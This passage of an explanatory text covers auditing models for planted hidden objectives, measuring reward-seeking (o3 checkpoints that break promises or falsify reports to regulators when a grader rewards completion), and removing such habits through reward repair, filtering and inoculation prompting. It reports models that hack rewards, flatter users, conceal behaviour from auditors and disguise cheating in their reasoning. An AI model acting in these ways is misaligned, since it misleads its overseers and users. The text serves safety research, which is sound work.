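An outside auditor may not have the training outputs or the rewards, and may not know which trait to look for. Researchers study this situation by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether someone else can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents about what reward models supposedly prefer, and the model began to behave in the ways the documents described.

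*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training them on documents about it, and in others by training them on example conversations that displayed it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from admitting to the behaviour.

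The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Three tools that used an additional model to write many varied prompts raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The best tool had the target model continue raw text outside the usual chat format.

Tools that examine the network's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. One tool, which altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping, because the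 auditor underused the tool, couldn't pick out the useful evidence or failed to turn it into a hypothesis.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but gains were modest on models trained on conversations. It is therefore uncertain how well these tools would find a habit that arose from reward. The auditor also only had to name the behaviour, which is much easier than finding its cause.

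### A fixed habit or an attempt to please the grader?

A coding model that always skips difficult tests might have learned only that trick, or it might be working out what its grader will accept. Its behavior would be the same in either case as long as the trick keeps earning reward. Turner, who argued that reward is not what trained systems aim for, conceded that there were no data on subtler forms of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) has since provided some.

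In this study, Apollo Research and OpenAI define a grader as any process that scores or monitors a model, and reward-seeking as the degree to which the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models tend to treat such statements as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

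They changed the beliefs through training instead. They wrote thousands of synthetic articles, memos and transcripts describing a grader that prefers, for example, list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. They then trained the model further on these documents, which taught it the claim. None of the documents described a model acting on the claim, so the model had no example to copy.

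One belief is not enough for a clear result. A model told that the grader likes list comprehensions might assume that users like them too, and write them to please the users. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of claims. In one copy, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and in the other the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

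$$\text{gap} = P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{grader prefers it}) - P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{users prefer it})$$

A model with a fixed habit should write comprehensions equally often in both copies, giving a gap of zero. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it follows users' preferences.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

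The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so these models seem to have learned something broader than particular tricks.

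### The o3 checkpoints

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers measured three choices of coding style on 14 sets of tasks, in which the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented EU law. On average, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly. Their tendency to favor one of the other authorities over another changed much less.

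The trend was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set of realistic programming exercises the estimated probability that the gap had grown at all was between 60% and 81%, depending on the opposing authority.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish the task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

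| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents describing a grader that favored finishing the task changed little. The documents describing a grader that favored honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the gap between the two sets was also small early in the run and large later.

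These results are good evidence that the late checkpoint's promise-breaking was not just a fixed routine. They do not show that the released o3 behaves this way, since the checkpoints had no safety training. They also come from a single training run, so they cannot show that reinforcement learning generally has this effect. Finally, they do not show why the model sides with the grader. It might value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and either would produce the same gap.

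The rise may also occur because later checkpoints recall the documents more often. In the longest passages of reasoning on ten of the task sets, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the early one. When Højmark and colleagues kept only the outputs whose reasoning recalled the claims correctly, the average gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on any of the ten sets, so the check relies on very few examples.

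Poor recall also makes a gap of zero hard to interpret. On the promise-keeping tasks, Kimi K2.5 almost never used Python's error-catching blocks, whichever authority supposedly preferred them. This could be a fixed habit, or the model may not have recalled the new belief when it wrote the code, since its reasoning mentioned the relevant claims in only about 1% of outputs.

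## Removing a habit

A developer who has traced a habit to its source can fix the reward that spread it, the examples a later model imitates, the prompts paired with those examples, or the instructions given to the finished model. The earlier fixes act on the cause, while the later ones are quicker but more likely to leave the tendency in place.

### Repairing the reward

The simplest repair is to delete the reward term that favours the habit, as OpenAI did after tracing the goblins. As with "voilà", this stops the habit from growing but does not reverse it. Under the exponential update, a penalty equal to the old bonus would take as many updates to undo the rise as the bonus took to produce it. Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the rise is often easier than training the habit out.

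The reward term that caused a habit may also have done something useful. The Nerdy reward encouraged a playful style that OpenAI wanted. The bicycle agent needed some reward for approaching its target, and potential-based shaping can provide one without rewarding the agent for riding in circles.

If the fault is inside a reward model, there is no separate term to delete. The developer can instead train the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature and label each pair a tie. Suppose the reward model adds $b$ points for a bulleted list. Under the usual formula for converting scores to probabilities, the loss on a tied pair is

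$$L(b) = -\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}} - \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{b}}$$

and its slope is the predicted chance that the list wins, minus one half. At $b = 0.2$ the slope is 0.05, so training lowers $b$, and it keeps doing so until $b$ reaches zero. A reward model could satisfy these pairs by giving every answer the same score, so the developer also needs pairs that differ only in something that matters, such as a correct calculation and the same calculation with one wrong digit.

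How well adding tied pairs works depends on why the reward model favoured lists. If the better answers in its training data happened to contain more lists, the tied pairs let it separate lists from quality, and the bonus can disappear. But suppose raters themselves prefer lists and choose them in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. That preference alone would give $b = \ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Adding an equal number of tied pairs lowers the average win rate to 55% and $b$ to 0.20. With nine tied pairs for every original one, $b$ is still 0.04, and a small advantage can compound over many updates.

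The method also requires someone to name the feature and know when it is irrelevant. A list is useful in a recipe, so labelling recipes with and without one as ties would teach the reward model something false. The double rewriting that Reber and colleagues use to measure a feature's effect could help produce cleaner pairs.

### Filtering the data

Filtering removes examples of the habit before another model is trained on them. A keyword filter is easy to run but misses related forms. Suppose 1,000 fine-tuning examples compare software bugs to small creatures, 700 of them using "goblin" or "gremlin" and the rest using "imp", "troll" or "little beast". A filter for the first two words leaves 300 examples of the same comparison. A model that learns the comparison from these may well write "goblin" again, since the word is already in its vocabulary. The filter also deletes unrelated uses, such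 as a question about a fantasy novel. A classifier based on meaning should catch more related forms, although it also makes mistakes.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained models on a small set of supposedly clean examples and a larger set of bad ones marked with a special prompt. Bad examples misplaced in the clean set substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while clean examples misplaced in the marked set made comparatively little difference. Developers should therefore leave doubtful examples out of the clean set.

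Strict filtering discards good behaviour along with bad when both occur in the same examples, as in a well-documented program with a security hole. Dymkiewicz and colleagues studied cases in which only 5% of examples were clean. Models trained only on those clean examples retained much less of the wanted behaviour than models trained on twenty times as many clean examples.

A few missed examples can also leave a problem that ordinary tests don't reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code in the data, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for each answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure examples.

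Later training on good examples had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misalignment fell almost to zero on the standard questions, but with the Python prompt it was about ten times as common, at 0.41%. Even that rate was a large improvement, so the later training did more than hide the problem.

### Inoculation prompting

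*Inoculation prompting* keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. Two teams published the method at the same time, in October 2025. One of them, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used it as follows:

1. Write several instructions that ask for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes only the visible test.
2. Try them on the model before training, and choose one that reliably produces the behaviour.
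3. Add it to the prompts in the training data, leaving the answers unchanged.
4. Fine-tune the model as usual.
5. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. Suppose a model hard-codes a test answer 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 60% of the time when asked to. If we treat this as a single yes-or-no choice, where $p$ is the probability of hard-coding, training on one example of it raises the log-odds in proportion to $1-p$. This factor is 0.99 under the ordinary prompt and 0.40 with the instruction. The model can also learn to associate the behaviour with the instruction, which will be absent later.

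Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both traits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

Wichers and colleagues tried four more practical cases. In one, they trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, probably because it still learned Python and the answer format from the bad programs. In another, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings in training but tended to have low ones in the test. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to this false cue. The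 method also reduced hostility in replies to Reddit posts and agreement with users' wrong answers.

Instructions that produced more of the behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. But none of the instructions made the original Qwen model hard-code answers, and some still protected it from learning the habit. The explanation based on surprise doesn't easily account for this, unless the instructions raised the probability of hard-coding too little for the researchers to detect.

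Inoculation can also limit how far a narrow habit spreads into broader misconduct. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking and on unpopular artistic tastes, and each dataset made the model more broadly misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three cases. The models still had the narrow habits, including writing insecure code, perhaps because the prompt described malice and not the habit. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong prompt cut misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

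Most of these experiments used imitation. For training with verifiable rewards, *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time when the prompt hinted at it, and almost never after the researchers removed the hint. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also reports that Anthropic has used the method in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

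### Where inoculation fails

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change its effect. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but the prompt was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Prompts that asked the model to praise the user reduced praise, but most were no better than ordinary training at keeping the model from agreeing with wrong answers, and some were worse.

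A prompt that reduces a habit may not produce the right behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested 16 prompts on questions where the user proposes a wrong answer. When placed after the user's message, the prompts reduced agreement with the wrong answer by an average of 20.9 percentage points, but the models properly corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses. They mostly refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake. A developer who measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the prompts had fixed the problem.

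Part of the benefit may also come from a simpler effect. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) point out that any fixed training prompt can tie what a model learns to that prompt, including behaviour the developer wants. This effect cannot explain the whole benefit, because irrelevant instructions worked much less well in both original studies.

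The most serious weakness of inoculation prompting is that the behaviour can return when the prompt is used again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, among 3,000 harmless examples. When later asked for its name in the same answer format, a model trained without an inoculation prompt claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Training with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character nearly eliminated this in most runs, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers restored the prompt. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the persona in some runs. Another inoculation prompt gave much better results, so these figures are not typical of the method.

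Two refinements to inoculation make accidental triggering less likely. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated their clean examples until these made up 25% of training, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and inoculated the rest. This method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all six of their set-ups and preserved more of the wanted behaviour than standard inoculation.

Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token that users cannot type. They trained Qwen on reckless advice about extreme sports, then gave the finished model the English instruction. Its misalignment rate was 0.1%, compared with 32% for a model inoculated in English by Dymkiewicz's method. But the token failed on sycophancy and harassment. On one sycophancy task, OLMo agreed with wrong answers 18.1% of the time after this treatment and 14.9% without any inoculation. Africa and Holmes conclude that their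 method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. Using the models' weights, they found strange strings of text that brought much of it back in Gemma and some in OLMo.

### Rewarding good behaviour

OpenAI tried a broader approach in June 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with synthetic conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer.

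The model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on three. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant gains on a representative set of ten evaluations. The improvement therefore seems to come from the reward and not just the new conversations.

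Another version, trained only on health conversations, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. So good conduct can spread beyond the tasks used to train it, as bad conduct sometimes does. But a score of 0.400 still means a lot of cheating, and a developer who wants to remove one specific habit would probably still need a targeted repair.

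Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the improvement lasted when they tried to undo it. A prompt asking for bad medical guidance lowered the ordinary model's average health score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the specially trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. In a stronger test, they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test, fell by 0.31 for the specially trained model and 0.35 for the comparison model. Scores on general questions about alignment fell by 0.07 for the specially trained model and 0.46 for the comparison model.

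The researchers acknowledge an important flaw in this last comparison. The comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning at all, so any long period of reinforcement learning might have made the model equally resistant. If so, such training could make bad habits harder to remove too. The special training also raised refusals in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%. Higher refusal does not explain most of the gains, because the specially trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only questions that both models answered.

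### Penalties and instructions

A direct penalty subtracts reward whenever the habit appears. It can work well if it targets the behaviour itself, as the penalty for unnecessary tool calls did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. But a penalty for one visible form of the habit can shift the model to another form. Suppose a style reward gives any creature metaphor 0.06, and the developer subtracts 0.2 for the word "goblin". An answer with a goblin now scores 0.14 less than a plain answer, but an answer with an imp still scores 0.06 more, so training replaces goblins with imps. More generally, penalising the visible signs of a habit can teach a model to conceal it. If every answer already contains the habit, the developer must first restore variety, for instance with the remedies for premature commitment.

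An instruction such as "never mention goblins" is faster still, because it requires no training. But it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the habit can return when the instruction is missing or the model ignores it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two other puzzles with deliberate loopholes, and found that some cheating continued even when the prompt forbade it. In Wichers and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, the best of seven warnings that the user might be wrong made only a minor difference to a model trained without inoculation.

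Forbidding a behaviour during training works poorly if the training still rewards it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that such bans delayed and reduced cheating in four models but did not prevent it, and that the models' reasoning often disguised what they were doing. One model could still identify the tricks as reward hacks, yet described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

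### A worked repair

Suppose a chat model has begun to write "I've double-checked this" after calculations it has not checked. Such claims follow 12% of its calculations, up from 0.5% in the previous version. A sensible order of repair would be:

1. **Measure the habit.** The developer collects varied calculation questions and counts every unsupported claim of checking, including "verified" and "I went over the figures again". The developer also counts genuine checks, which the repair should preserve.
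2. **Limit the harm.** A temporary instruction tells the live model not to claim checks that it has not made.
3. **Repair the reward.** A paired-output audit points to a reward model meant to encourage reliability, and double rewriting shows that the claim itself adds 0.3 points. The developer retrains the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in the claim, marking the false claim as worse. New pairs then show whether the bonus has gone.
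4. **Clean the data.** A classifier finds false claims in the fine-tuning examples, and the developer deletes those sentences or the whole examples. If too few good calculations would remain, the developer keeps some of the bad examples with an inoculation prompt and repeats the clean ones under varied ordinary prompts.
5. **Retrain the model.** Training restarts from a checkpoint made before the claims became common. If none exists, the developer adds a small penalty for false claims and checks that some answers in each group leave them out.

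The developer retests the model on new questions, without the temporary instruction. If the model makes no false claims in 3,000 calculations, the true rate on such questions is probably below 0.1%, because a rate of 0.1% would produce at least one false claim about 95% of the time. The developer then repeats the test with prompts that resemble the training data, with any inoculation prompt and its opposite, and with real conversations. The model should still make genuine checks at least as often as before, and it should not have switched to another empty assurance, such as "I'm certain of this".

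A developer who had to train the habit out of an affected model can also test whether the tendency behind it remains. The developer gives the repaired model and a copy that never had the habit the same small amount of further training, with a few false claims among the examples. If false claims appear much faster in the repaired model than in the copy, the repair suppressed the habit without removing the tendency.
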